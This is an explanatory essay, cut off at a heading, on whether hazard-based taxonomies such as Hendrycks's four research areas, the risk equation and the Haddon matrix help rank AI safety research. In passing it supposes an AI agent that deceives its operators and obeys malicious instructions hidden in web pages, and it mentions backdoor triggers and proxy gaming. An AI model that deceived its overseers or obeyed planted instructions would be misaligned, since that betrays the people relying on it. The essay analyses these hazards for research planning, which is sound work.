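# Do hazard-based taxonomies usefully organize AI alignment research priorities?

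## What a hazard-based taxonomy is and what would make one useful

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, and it includes very different kinds of work. Some researchers search for inputs that make a chatbot misbehave, while others study the internal workings of neural networks or test whether a model could help a novice build a weapon. A hazard-based taxonomy sorts this work by how it addresses hazards, or sources of danger. A project might help a system withstand a hazard, help people notice it, or reduce it.

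People want a taxonomy because they have to choose among many lines of research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, collects about 800 links. According to its *Methodology* page, these fall under roughly 70 research agendas. The 2024 edition had about 300 links, but the compilers attribute the growth partly to searching harder. They spent about two hours on each entry and still call the result too long to read. The full field is larger still, because they left out misuse of AI, policy and society's resilience to accidents.

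Funders and job seekers both have to work out which AI safety problems to prioritize. Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million in five months and listed 21 areas it hoped to support (*A Call for AI Safety Research*, 2025). In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg described reading faculty and mentor pages one by one while applying for research jobs, then collecting the projects from four fellowship programmes and tagging them by theme to see where the field was concentrating its effort. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues had already complained in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) that it is "often unclear what problems to prioritize". They responded by sorting the field according to what research does about hazards.

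### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability, harm and risk

The vocabulary comes from general risk analysis, and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) adapted it for AI. Driving to work illustrates the terms. A hazard is something with the potential to cause harm, such as a heavy car moving at speed. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems face the hazard, and a driver can reduce it by keeping to safer roads. Vulnerability is how susceptible they are to damage from the hazard, and a seatbelt lowers it. Harm is the damage itself, such as a broken rib. Risk is the prospect of harm, including both how likely it is and how bad it would be. Hendrycks and Mazeika write it as a notional formula, hazard × exposure × vulnerability. They also consider the ability to cope, which is the capacity to respond to and recover from harm once it has begun, and which a fast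 ambulance improves.

Separating these terms is useful because each one suggests a different way to reduce risk. Driving more slowly reduces only the hazard, while wearing a seatbelt reduces only the driver's vulnerability. Someone who thinks of road safety only as careful driving may never consider seatbelts.

The terms fit AI less well than they fit cars. An AI system can be the source of danger, as when a model deceives its users, or the thing in danger, as when an attacker feeds it inputs that make it fail. Anyone using the terms has to decide which role the system has, and sometimes it has both.

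### Two meanings of "alignment"

In its broad sense, alignment means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines it as creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and notes that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent.

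Hendrycks and Mazeika use "alignment" more narrowly, to mean research that makes the AI system itself less hazardous, for example by reducing dishonesty, power-seeking tendencies or hazardous goals. Many people who use the word broadly would count a tool that catches a model lying as alignment research. In the narrow sense it is monitoring, because it doesn't make the model less dishonest. A year earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had described alignment as building models that represent human values and safely optimize them, which is closer to the broad meaning.

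A question about priorities in alignment research can therefore be read broadly, as covering nearly all technical safety work, or narrowly, as covering only the work that the taxonomy classifies as alignment. The broad reading leaves a taxonomy plenty to sort, while under the narrow one, defining alignment already does a good part of the sorting.

### A list and a grid

Hendrycks and Mazeika divide AI safety research into a list of four areas: robustness, which helps AI systems withstand adversaries and unusual events; monitoring, which helps people identify hazards in AI systems and their use; alignment in the narrow sense; and systemic safety, which deals with hazards in the setting around AI systems, such as weak cybersecurity or poor institutional decisions. Each area is a kind of work, and sorting a project means giving it one of the four labels.

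The Haddon matrix is a grid devised for injury prevention by William Haddon Jr., a physician who became president of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Its rows are the phases before, during and after a harmful event. Its columns are factors that shape the event: the person at risk, the vehicle that carries the damaging energy, and the physical and social surroundings. Each countermeasure goes in the cell for its phase and factor. *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (Haddon, 1980) uses the example of an industrial machine that can trap a worker's hand. A shield over the moving parts belongs before the event, an automatic shutoff during it, and rehabilitation after it.

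The difference matters most in areas where nobody is working. A person drawing up a list tends to start from work that exists or that they have thought of, so every heading has something under it. Crossing three phases with four factors produces 12 cells whether or not anyone has an idea for each, and an empty cell is hard to overlook. Some cells may be empty because those combinations offer little to do. A list can get part of the same effect if its author derives the headings from a theory of how harm arises, and Hendrycks and Mazeika took a step toward this by tying their four areas to the risk equation.

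### Describing a field, finding its gaps and ranking its options

People want at least three things from a taxonomy, and a scheme that serves one of them well may be no help with the others.

The most modest purpose of a taxonomy is description. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* aims to help new researchers get their bearings and find people to talk to. Its categories can be loose, because that doesn't hinder a reader who only wants to look something up. The review lists some people and papers under several headings, and it split and merged agendas along the way. It also changed its main division from "control" versus "understanding" in 2024 to "black-box" versus "white-box" in 2025 (roughly, whether a method works from a model's outputs or from its internals).

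Finding gaps is harder, because the categories must include work that nobody is doing yet. The 2025 edition of the Singapore document grouped research into risk assessment, development, and control of systems after deployment. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which covers work that prepares society for AI failures and misuse and helps it respond. Casper and Mindermann attribute the change to growing numbers of incidents, which showed that prevention alone was not enough. The incidents, rather than the old three-part scheme, prompted the addition. A grid with a post-event row would already have had a place for at least some of that work, though people might not have acted on the gap.

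Ranking research areas requires information that categories do not contain. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) remarked in *Expert Survey* that several good overviews describe the field but none explicitly tries to rank research directions. They sorted 105 research areas into 20 categories, but their ranking came from the scores of 53 experts, who rated the areas they knew on importance (whether solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether about $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress). The researchers then multiplied each area's two average scores.

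The dollar figure in that second question strongly affects the ranking. Eight areas came out as highly important but not tractable at that scale, so a funder with a much larger budget could reasonably rank the same 105 areas differently. Budgets are also uncertain. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, began with the possibility that leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years and asked how exposed safety funding would be, a question that no way of sorting research can answer.

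The same limit applies in injury prevention. Haddon listed setting priorities as one use of the matrix, but the priorities were to rest on the costs and effects of each countermeasure, which someone has to find out separately. He warned that the matrix is an aid to judgment and offers no formula for what to do in a particular case. *A Systematic Analytic Approach to Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Planning* applies the matrix to disease outbreaks in much the same way. Planners break the problem into 12 cells and can then run a decision analysis within each cell to pick the most feasible or influential actions.

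### Four tests

*Does the division cover the ways harm can be reduced?* Haddon drew up ten general strategies and argued that they cover every measure available against any environmental hazard, from never creating the hazard to repairing and rehabilitating what it has damaged. A division of AI research with no place for one of these strategies has a gap, unless its makers left that work out on purpose. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, deliberately omitted governance to keep their survey to technical work. That was sensible for a survey, but a funder who treated its 105 areas as a complete list would miss governance.

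A useful taxonomy would lead two informed people to put the same work in the same category, and there are already grounds to doubt that this would happen. Hendrycks and colleagues classified research on making models honest as monitoring, because people can oversee a model better if its outputs reflect what it believes. A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika listed dishonesty among the hazards that alignment research addresses. Both placements make sense, and Hendrycks was the lead author both times. The classification of robustness has changed even more. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study that classifies 69,290 papers, notes that older technical agendas counted robustness as safety, but it reserves "AI safety" for work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. It puts truthfulness, reliability and explainability in a separate category because two fields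 claim that work. Open Philanthropy acknowledged "overlap and ambiguity" in its own grouping.

Disagreements like these matter little when a taxonomy serves only as a directory, but they matter a great deal when someone counts papers or dollars by category and concludes that an area is neglected. Moving one large topic to another category can create or remove an apparent gap. A proper test would have several informed people independently sort the same projects using the same definitions, then measure how much their agreement exceeds chance.

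A taxonomy helps rank research if knowing a project's category changes a sensible person's estimate of how much good the project would do. Open Philanthropy's call allows a rough check, because its evaluators grouped the 21 areas into five clusters and starred eight favourites. Four of the eight are in a single cluster of five areas, on attacking AI systems to expose their weaknesses, so knowing an area's cluster gives some indication of its priority. But the other four are spread over three clusters, and the cluster on model transparency contains both a starred area and one for which the funder set a high bar. The stars also reflect one funder's judgment, and Open Philanthropy said its list leaned toward areas its evaluators knew. These clusters are not hazard-based, but the same check works on the four hazard-based areas. If the best and worst projects in robustness differ in value as much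 as the best and worst in the whole field, then knowing that a project is about robustness does very little to help a funder rank it.

The hardest question to settle is probably whether anyone chose differently because of the taxonomy. A field can adopt its vocabulary without any change in which grants are made, and a funder can sort a portfolio into four areas after choosing every grant for other reasons. Good evidence would be a funder who used the taxonomy to notice an area with little work and put money there, or a researcher who changed topic and gave the taxonomy as the reason. Growth in an area after the taxonomy appeared is much weaker evidence, because new AI systems and incidents could have drawn people to the same work anyway.

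## The risk equation and the four research areas

Hendrycks and colleagues published the four-area division in September 2021, in a paper for technical researchers in machine learning (ML). They wanted to set out problems that these researchers could start on within a few years, emphasizing long-term risks and rare, extreme events. They also argued that the work shouldn't be delayed, citing an estimate from a report for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions come early in a system's development. Their example was the Internet, which its designers built as an academic tool without security in mind, leaving engineers to patch it for decades.

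Other researchers had already divided the field. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues grouped the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by what goes wrong. The designers may give a system the wrong objective or one that is impractical to check often, or the system may misbehave while it is still learning. In 2018 DeepMind's safety team proposed three areas: specification (defining what a system should do), robustness (making it withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in operation). Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that robustness and parts of alignment extended themes from the 2016 paper. They added topics including unexpected abilities in large models and hazards in the setting around an AI system.

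### Twelve problems in four areas

Robustness covers two problems. The first is "Black Swans" and tail risks, which are rare or unprecedented events that do great damage. In the 2010 Flash Crash, automated trading systems overreacted to an oddity in the market, created a feedback loop and wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. A more everyday case is a self-driving car, which has to recognize a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden and ignore one printed on a shirt. The second problem is adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail. Most researchers at the time studied attackers who could alter an image only slightly, within a fixed mathematical limit. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted research to cover a wider range of attacks, because real attackers can make obvious changes, such as rotating an image to get it past a copyright filter.

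Monitoring includes three problems. The first is anomaly detection, which warns operators about unusual events such as a fault or a new kind of misuse. A good detector catches most real hazards and raises few false alarms, because operators who hear alarms all day start to ignore them. The second is representative outputs, where researchers try to make a model's statements about itself match its behaviour. If a well-calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain on many occasions, it rains on 70% of them, and people can use such figures to decide when to override the model. The third is hidden functionality. An attacker might train a facial recognition system to admit anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. Some hidden abilities arise without an attacker. For example, larger versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could do arithmetic that nobody had explicitly taught them. Hendrycks and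 colleagues urged large research groups to begin scanning models for hazardous hidden abilities.

Alignment is the largest area, with five problems, and all of them concern the objective that a system pursues:

- Value learning tries to capture things that are hard to measure, such as wellbeing. Companies find clicks and watch time much easier to measure, and maximizing those can work against wellbeing.
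- Translating values into action addresses the gap between knowing what people value and acting on it. A system may break its goal into smaller goals and then pursue those at the expense of the original.
- Proxy gaming occurs when a system exploits flaws in the stand-in that its designers used for their real goal. In one boat-racing game, an AI agent earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.
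- Value clarification means using AI to help people work out what their goals should be. The paper suggests starting with a system that could do well in a philosophy olympiad.
- Work on unintended consequences includes designing agents that prefer actions they can easily undo.

The paper lists two problems under systemic safety and describes the area as incomplete. The first is using machine learning for cybersecurity, such as finding and patching flaws in ordinary software, because an attacker who controls the software around an AI system may be able to control the system too. The second is improving institutions' decisions with tools that forecast events or suggest considerations that leaders have missed. Nuclear weapons, for example, are a dependable technology, yet misunderstandings and political turbulence during the Cold War brought the world close to disaster several times.

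That example has a parallel in safety engineering. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies lessons from the engineer Nancy Leveson to AI, starting with her point that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. It criticizes earlier AI safety work, including the 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, for concentrating on the internal technical parts of AI systems. The systemic safety area only partly addresses that criticism. Hendrycks and colleagues called policy and governance work "integral to safe deployment" but left it out because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers. The area therefore covers only how machine learning can help with problems around AI systems, which is much narrower than the problems themselves.

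### Did the hazards or the areas come first?

Hendrycks and colleagues could have derived their areas from an account of how harm arises, or grouped existing research topics and added the hazard vocabulary afterwards. Only the first method would give readers much reason to expect the areas to cover everything.

The paper's wording offers some evidence about which happened. Hendrycks and colleagues posted five versions between 28 September 2021 and 16 June 2022. The abstract in the paper itself keeps the older wording, in which robustness means "withstanding hazards" and monitoring means "identifying hazards", but alignment means "steering ML systems". It calls the fourth area "External Safety" and describes it as "reducing hazards in deployment". By the June 2022 version, the abstract on the paper's listing page described alignment as "reducing inherent model hazards" and renamed the fourth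 area "Systemic Safety", which reduces "systemic hazards". In the paper, the fifth section is headed "Systemic Safety", but the summary table near the front still lists "External Safety".

Three of the four areas already had hazard language in the older wording, so the vocabulary was not entirely an afterthought. The exception is alignment, which was described as "steering", a word for how people direct a system that doesn't mention danger. That older description fits the area better, since the paper groups alignment problems by what makes an objective hard to get right: specifying it, optimizing it, keeping it from being gamed and avoiding side effects.

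Some of the contents also fit poorly under the hazard labels. The monitoring area includes training methods that stop a model from acquiring a dangerous ability, and methods that make it forget one it already has. Both reduce a hazard in the model, which is supposed to fall under alignment. They are probably under monitoring because a researcher who finds a dangerous ability will want to remove it. That is a sensible way to arrange a research agenda, but it groups the methods by topic rather than by the hazard-based definitions.

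Hendrycks and colleagues link the areas to risk analysis most fully in an appendix footnote about a wet floor. They treat risk as the prevalence of a hazard multiplied by people's exposure to it and by its harmful effect. A fan that dries the floor faster lowers the risk, which they compare to systemic safety. Warning signs lower it by reducing exposure, if people heed them, and correspond to monitoring. Young adults face less risk than elderly people because they are less vulnerable to a fall, and this lower vulnerability corresponds to robustness.

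The example has no counterpart for alignment, although the footnote later explains that alignment makes systems "inherently less hazardous". A less slippery floor would be the obvious counterpart. The fan is also an odd choice for systemic safety, because it acts on the hazard itself and is systemic only in that it comes from outside the floor. These flaws are small, but they suggest that Hendrycks and colleagues were explaining areas they had already chosen. They never claimed to have derived the areas from a formula, and they presented their list of problems as incomplete.

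### Matching problems to risks and hazards

The appendix also has tables that match each of the 12 problems to the risks and hazards it addresses. The table of risks uses four headings adapted from the US Department of Defense. ML system risks threaten the reliable operation of a single AI system in the near term. Operational risks affect an organization's ability to run such a system safely. Institutional and societal risks affect whether the wider institutions that shape AI can act in an informed and prudent way. Future risks cover all of these over a longer period.

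The authors ticked future risks for every problem, reasoning that organizations and institutions will come to depend more on ML systems, so that anything that makes the systems safer will eventually help the institutions too. The near-term headings distinguish the areas better. Counting the ticks in each area gives the following:

| Area | Problems in the area | Reduce ML system risks | Reduce operational risks | Reduce institutional and societal risks |
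|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Alignment | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Systemic safety | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Like the Haddon matrix, the table crosses two sets of headings, which makes gaps visible. No problem in robustness or monitoring has a tick for near-term institutional and societal risks. The authors may have thought such work impossible or had no example in mind, and the table doesn't show which. One possible example is a tool that helps regulators notice unusual patterns of failure across many companies. Hendrycks and colleagues did mention auditing tools for regulators, but as a possible future part of systemic safety.

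The table of hazards has five headings. Known unknowns are hazards that people have identified but don't fully understand, while unknown unknowns are hazards that nobody has identified. Emergence covers hazards that appear only when a system grows or its parts combine. Long tails are extreme and unusual events, and the fifth heading is adversaries and deception. The paper notes that these headings overlap and leave some hazards out. For example, a newly emerged ability is an unknown unknown until someone detects it. The stock market crash of 1987 was a known unknown to a few far-sighted people and an unknown unknown to nearly everyone else.

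Each of the four areas contains at least one problem with a tick for each of the five hazards. We can therefore infer very little from a project's area about which of these hazards it addresses. Individual problems vary far more. Anomaly detection has ticks for all five hazards, adversarial robustness for two, and value learning for known unknowns alone. Someone worried about a particular hazard would learn more from the rows for individual problems than from the four area headings.

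The authors also defined a tick in the hazard table in a way that doesn't quite fit their own scheme. It means that work on the problem directly reduces vulnerability or exposure to a hazard. That leaves no way to record work that reduces the hazard itself, yet every alignment problem has at least one tick. (A third table scores the problems on importance, neglectedness and tractability.)

### The risk equation

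Hendrycks and Mazeika gave the link between areas and risk a more exact form in 2022. For a single hazard, they wrote:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here combines a hazard's severity and prevalence. This is tidier than the wet-floor footnote, which combined a hazard's severity and the frailty of the person who encounters it in one "effect".

Hendrycks and Mazeika then matched the four research areas to the terms of the risk equation. Robustness reduces vulnerability, and monitoring reduces exposure. Alignment reduces the prevalence and severity of hazards that the model itself poses. Systemic safety reduces all three terms for systemic risks.

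Monitoring is the least obvious of these assignments, since finding a hazard doesn't in itself reduce exposure to it. Hendrycks and Mazeika used anomaly detection as their running example. A detector can flag strange behaviour before a system drifts into a more dangerous state, and it can trigger a fail-safe, a feature that makes the system fail gracefully. Exposure falls because of the response to the detection, so it doesn't fall if operators ignore the warning and there is no fail-safe.

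Systemic safety is defined by where the hazard lies, whereas each of the other three areas is defined by a term in the risk equation. The division therefore depends on two questions, which term the work reduces and whether the danger comes from the AI system or from its surroundings. Asking both questions of every project would give six combinations. The four-area division keeps the three for the AI system roughly separate and merges the other three into systemic safety. Work that makes a power grid less vulnerable to cyberattack therefore gets the same label as work that makes political leaders less likely to start an AI arms race, though the two have little in common.

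#### What the multiplication sign means

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that the "×" in their equation "merely indicates interaction", and they gave no units or method for measuring any of the terms. On this reading, the equation means that the value of reducing one term depends on the others, which is a modest but useful claim. A seatbelt, for example, does little good in a car that is never driven. The equation doesn't establish that halving exposure halves risk, and it can't be used to show that a monitoring project will prevent more harm than an alignment project.

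For several hazards, they suggested weighting each hazard's risk by that hazard's probability and adding the results to get an expected risk. Anyone using real numbers would have to avoid counting frequency twice, since "hazard" already includes prevalence.

They also gave an extended version:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

They explained that people who lost control of a very powerful AI might have no ability to cope, and that an existential catastrophe is permanent by definition. They concluded that the equation "shows the risk of such events is limitlessly great". This treats the formula as literal arithmetic, which their remark about "×" had discouraged. It would also prevent the formula from being used to compare two safety measures. If the ability to cope is zero and the top of the fraction is not, the risk is unlimited however small the hazard, exposure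 and vulnerability become, so halving the hazard would not change the result.

Elsewhere in the paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika used a measure that avoids this difficulty. If an event has probability *p* of going well, its "nines of reliability" are *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*). A 90% chance of success is one nine, and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine divides the chance of failure by ten. Under the simplifying assumption that an existential catastrophe strikes at random at a constant average rate, one more nine makes civilization last ten times as long on average. The measure gives permanent disaster a finite probability that people can keep reducing, which is a better basis for choosing research than an infinite risk.

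The extended equation also includes a term, ability to cope, that none of the four areas is responsible for improving. Hendrycks and Mazeika listed hazard, exposure and vulnerability as the terms on which systemic safety acts, but did not assign ability to cope to any area. The teaching material built on their work has the same omission. *Summary of ML Safety Course*, a set of notes on an introductory course, matches alignment, robustness and monitoring to one term each and describes systemic safety as lowering risk generally. It states that a lack of ability to cope raises risk, but does not name an area that would improve that ability.

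#### Causes that don't fit a chain

Splitting risk into terms works best when someone can say which hazard the research affects, and how. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubted that this is always possible. Drawing on Leveson's work, they argued that safety depends on many interacting influences, and that asking researchers to link their work directly to a specific failure excludes useful work with indirect effects. Their examples of these influences include an organization's safety culture, the cost of adding safety features, and competition that pushes teams to cut corners. A cheaper safety feature, for instance, may prevent several kinds of accidents because more developers install it.

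They handled this by assigning such influences to monitoring and systemic safety. *The Missing Variable* (2025) instead adds a "socio-technical alignment" variable to the traditional risk expression, which concerns how a technology fits with the people and institutions around it. A separate variable forces an assessor to consider this fit but doesn't make it easier to measure. The new variable will also overlap with the old ones if culture and competition affect exposure and vulnerability too.

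### A worked example with two hazards

The following example uses invented numbers to show what the equation implies when someone treats it as arithmetic. It doesn't estimate any real risk.

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that faces two hazards, both certain to be present. Outsiders send it malicious instructions hidden in web pages, and the agent tends to deceive its operators. The malicious instructions have a hazard score of 4, an exposure of 0.5 and a vulnerability of 0.5. The deceptive tendency is worse, with a hazard score of 8 and the same vulnerability, but its exposure is 0.25 because the company uses the agent for fewer tasks where deception could do damage.

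- Malicious instructions: 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1
- Deceptive tendency: 8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 1
- Total risk: 2

A robustness team now halves the agent's vulnerability to hidden instructions by training it to resist them. The first risk falls to 4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5. The second stays at 1, because resisting outsiders' instructions doesn't reduce the agent's own tendency to deceive. The total falls from 2 to 1.5. A single equation for all "AI risk", with one vulnerability term, would have given a total of 1.

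If the robustness team halves the same vulnerability again, the total falls only to 1.25, and further halvings can never bring it below 1. If an alignment team instead halves the deceptive tendency after the first robustness improvement, the total falls from 1.5 to 1. At that point, the alignment work is worth twice as much as the second round of robustness work, assuming both require the same resources.

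The case for working in several areas depends heavily on there being several hazards. If the malicious instructions were the only hazard, halving vulnerability twice would give 4 × 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.25, and halving vulnerability and exposure once each would give 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25. Since the risk is the same either way, a funder facing one hazard should keep paying for whichever halving is cheapest at the time. The cheapest option would probably change, because the easy improvements to any one defence run out, but the equation doesn't capture this because it has no term for research costs.

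The example also makes the four-area division look more useful than it would be in practice, because each team affects only one hazard. The appendix of the 2021 paper suggests that some work affects many more, with anomaly detection helping against all five kinds of hazard listed there. A monitoring team that halved exposure to both of the company's hazards would cut the original total from 2 to 1. To compare projects this way, a funder has to know which hazards each project affects and by how much, which can't be learned from the name of the research area.

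### The case for the division

The division's most obvious advantage is that people can learn it quickly. It has only four areas and three main terms, and the terms also apply to familiar dangers such as flu, the example in the ML Safety course notes. A student who has learned them can ask whether an unfamiliar AI project makes the danger smaller, keeps people or systems away from it, or helps them withstand it. The answer may be unclear for some projects, but asking is still useful in a field where, as Hendrycks and Mazeika complained, discussions of risk tended to be vague.

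The terms hazard, exposure and vulnerability are also useful because other fields already use them. A chemical engineer or a security specialist can join a discussion of AI safety without first accepting a theory about how advanced AI will behave. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review that builds on a DeepMind classification, instead sorts research by eight types of risk, including adversarial attacks, "lack of monitoring" and a lack of systemic safety. The risk equation gives a reason to separate attacks from missing monitoring, since an attack is a source of danger and missing monitoring is the absence of a protection.

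Another advantage of the division is that it groups near-term and long-term work together. In adversarial robustness, for example, studying how attackers fool malware detectors addresses an immediate practical problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika expected that future developers might use one AI system to score how well another system's actions serve human values. The second system would then have an incentive to find errors in the first, much as attackers look for inputs that fool a detector. If the scoring system withstands this pressure, doing what people actually want may be easier for the second system than cheating. People who disagree strongly about how likely such a future is can still agree that research on withstanding attacks is worth doing.

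The same breadth makes it easy to overstate what a project contributes. A paper on stop signs and a paper on a powerful system gaming its objective can share the heading "robustness" even if no method from one works on the other. Researchers have to test the hypothesis that the two problems are connected in future systems, because the shared label is not evidence for it.

The argument for layers of protection may matter most in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues suppose that one area succeeds and ask what could still go wrong. Even if researchers learned to give AI systems the right objectives, an unprecedented event could cause a system to pursue the wrong ones, attackers could compromise the software it runs on, and people could still use it maliciously. A field that worked only on alignment would therefore leave serious risks unaddressed, as the two-hazard example also shows on a smaller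 scale.

This is a good argument for pursuing several kinds of safety research, though it doesn't single out these four. Casper and Mindermann also adopt defence in depth, the engineering principle of layering protections so that one can stop what another misses, but their areas mostly follow the stages of building and using a system. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves suggested an alternative division that could cover a large share of safety research: AI security, which deals with adversaries; transparency, which helps people understand AI systems; and machine ethics, which aims to make artificial agents behave ethically. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's internal workings, would clearly belong under transparency, whereas the four-area division groups it with alarms and weather forecasts under monitoring.

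The most recent book-length treatment, Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), keeps both the systemic safety label and the equation. According to the audiobook contents listed on TuneIn, systemic safety has its own section in the third chapter, after sections on deceptive alignment and power-seeking. "The Classic Risk Equation" appears in the fourth chapter, on safety engineering, which also covers general design principles and rare, extreme events, with lessons from aircraft and nuclear power plants. The textbook thus introduces the equation as a general tool of safety engineering, the field it came from.

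## How the Haddon matrix works and what it did for road safety

When Haddon took up road safety, most people in the field tried to prevent crashes, usually by changing how people drove. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, gave the example of a driver who fails to see a car coming from the right at an intersection. People will probably blame the driver, even if structures near the corner blocked the view or the car itself restricted it.

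According to Haddon, car manufacturers that didn't want to provide better crash protection spent years arguing that safety was the individual's responsibility. With electricity, by contrast, engineers insulated wires, fitted fuses and put power lines out of reach, so people's safety depended very little on how careful they were.

Some people also argued that crashes were too rare to justify designing cars for them. In his late-1960s paper *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, Haddon replied that more than 1,000 Americans were dying on the roads every week. He estimated that in at least one car out of five, someone would at some point be injured by hitting the inside of the car.

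### De Haven's study of falls

Much of the evidence that people could survive severe crashes came from Hugh De Haven. He had lived through a serious plane crash as a pilot in the First World War and wondered why other people died in milder ones. He collected newspaper reports of people who had survived long falls, calculated the forces involved and compared them with the injuries. In 1942 he published an analysis of eight of these falls, from heights of 50 to 150 feet.

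The survivors had stopped in ways that spread out the force. If a falling body slows at a constant rate and air resistance is negligible, its deceleration in multiples of gravity is roughly the height of the fall divided by the stopping distance. Someone who falls 100 feet and stops within one inch decelerates at about 1,200 times gravity. If the ground gives way by six inches, the figure drops to about 200, although the person hits the ground at the same speed. De Haven later calculated that hitting a surface at 50 miles per hour could put less force on the head than slipping on ice, if the surface gave way by five or six inches.

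Other researchers confirmed that the body can tolerate a great deal of force. Baker and Haddon cite John Stapp, who slowed from 632 miles per hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds, an average of about 20 times gravity. He was properly strapped in and suffered no permanent injury. Haddon concluded that a substantial majority of the people who died in vehicles would have lived if the vehicles had held and cushioned them properly.

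This let road safety engineers try to make crashes less damaging as well as prevent them.

### Energy as the agent of injury

Haddon was trained in public health and wanted to analyse injuries the way epidemiologists analyse infections. That meant identifying the agent, the thing that must act for a particular kind of damage to occur. In malaria, for instance, the agent is the parasite, and the mosquito only carries it.

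Earlier attempts had picked the wrong agent. In 1949 John Gordon noticed that injuries vary by season, place and social group much as infections do, but he treated a loose board in a house as the counterpart of a germ, even though people can break a leg without one. In 1961 the psychologist James Gibson proposed that the agent is energy, whether mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. Haddon reached nearly the same conclusion independently three months later. He added agents that interfere with the body's normal energy exchange, such as water in drowning or carbon monoxide in poisoning.

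On this account, a moving car is also a vehicle in the epidemiologist's sense, because it carries mechanical energy to a person. Davis, in *Kinetic Energy Management, Haddon's Matrix, and Road Safety*, gives the usual formula for that energy, half the mass times the square of the speed. Doubling a car's speed therefore quadruples the energy that must be absorbed in a crash.

Once researchers had identified the agent, they could look for every point at which to stop or weaken it. They could reduce the energy, keep it away from people, or spread it out so that the body could bear it. Many of these measures work regardless of what caused the crash. A good guardrail, for example, protects both a drunk driver and a sober one whose brakes have failed.

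### Three phases and three factors

The matrix has three phases. The pre-event phase covers everything that affects whether damaging energy reaches a person. In the event phase, the energy acts on the person. In the post-event phase, other people try to limit the damage and restore the person's health.

Baker and Haddon used polio to explain the phases. Before a vaccine existed, parents kept children away from swimming pools during epidemics, a pre-event measure to prevent exposure to the virus. Vaccination belongs to the event phase because it stops the virus from causing paralysis once it has entered the body. Treatment and rehabilitation are post-event measures. A health service that considered only the pre-event phase would have overlooked vaccination.

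The simplest version of the matrix has nine cells instead of twelve, because it treats the physical and social environments as a single factor. The number of columns was never fixed. In *Applying the Haddon Matrix in the context of work-related road safety*, Murray, Watson and colleagues (2017) describe a 1972 version with ten columns, six of them for different kinds of people, such as pedestrians and motorcyclists.

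Haddon's full example of the industrial machine fills all nine cells:

| Phase | Human | Vehicle (the machine) | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Increase workers' ability to avoid injury | Shield the moving parts | Provide better supervision |
| Event | Don't hire workers with low injury thresholds | Automatic shutoff and alarm if the machine traps a worker | Alarms that other people can set off |
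| Post-event | Teach workers how to respond when injured | Emergency release for a hand still caught after the machine stops | Emergency care, later care and rehabilitation |

A factory owner who thinks safety means working carefully will probably start in the top left cell, with training. The other eight cells contain measures that still help when a worker makes a mistake. The emergency release is easy to overlook because it matters only after an accident, once someone has switched the machine off.

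The table also includes refusing to hire workers who are easily injured, which many people would reject. This might reduce injuries in the factory, but it would deny those people jobs. Haddon listed it as a possible tactic and didn't rank it against the others. Anyone who fills in the grid therefore still has to choose among the entries, since some may be unfair, expensive or useless.

Haddon added a results row at the bottom for damage to people, equipment, and the environment and society, with a grand total. He also allowed arrows between cells to show interactions. For example, an arrow might link the worker's body to the machine in the event phase, because the injury depends on both the strength of the body and the force of the machine. Most published versions leave out the arrows, which makes the cells look more independent than they are.

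### What Haddon wanted people to do with it

Haddon gave the matrix three uses. Going through it cell by cell, planners could review:

- past and possible future spending and activities, and how well each works;
- the research and other knowledge that already exists, and what people still need to find out;
- the priorities for countermeasures, judged by their costs and by how much they reduce injuries.

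The second use comes closest to choosing what to research. A cell may contain a promising measure that nobody has tested, which calls for a trial, or a problem for which nobody has a measure, which calls for inventing one.

The third use depends on evidence that was scarce at the time. Baker and Haddon complained that people seldom evaluated safety measures properly and mostly chose the ones that seemed reasonable. They described one careful exception, in which researchers tested safety belt advertisements in a community with two television cables by showing them on only one cable. The people who saw the advertisements wore belts no more often than before. Running the campaign nationally would have cost about seven million dollars.

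The Haddon matrix has a place for both seat belt advertisements and airbags, but researchers needed the trial to find out that the advertisements didn't work.

### Rules for choosing a cell

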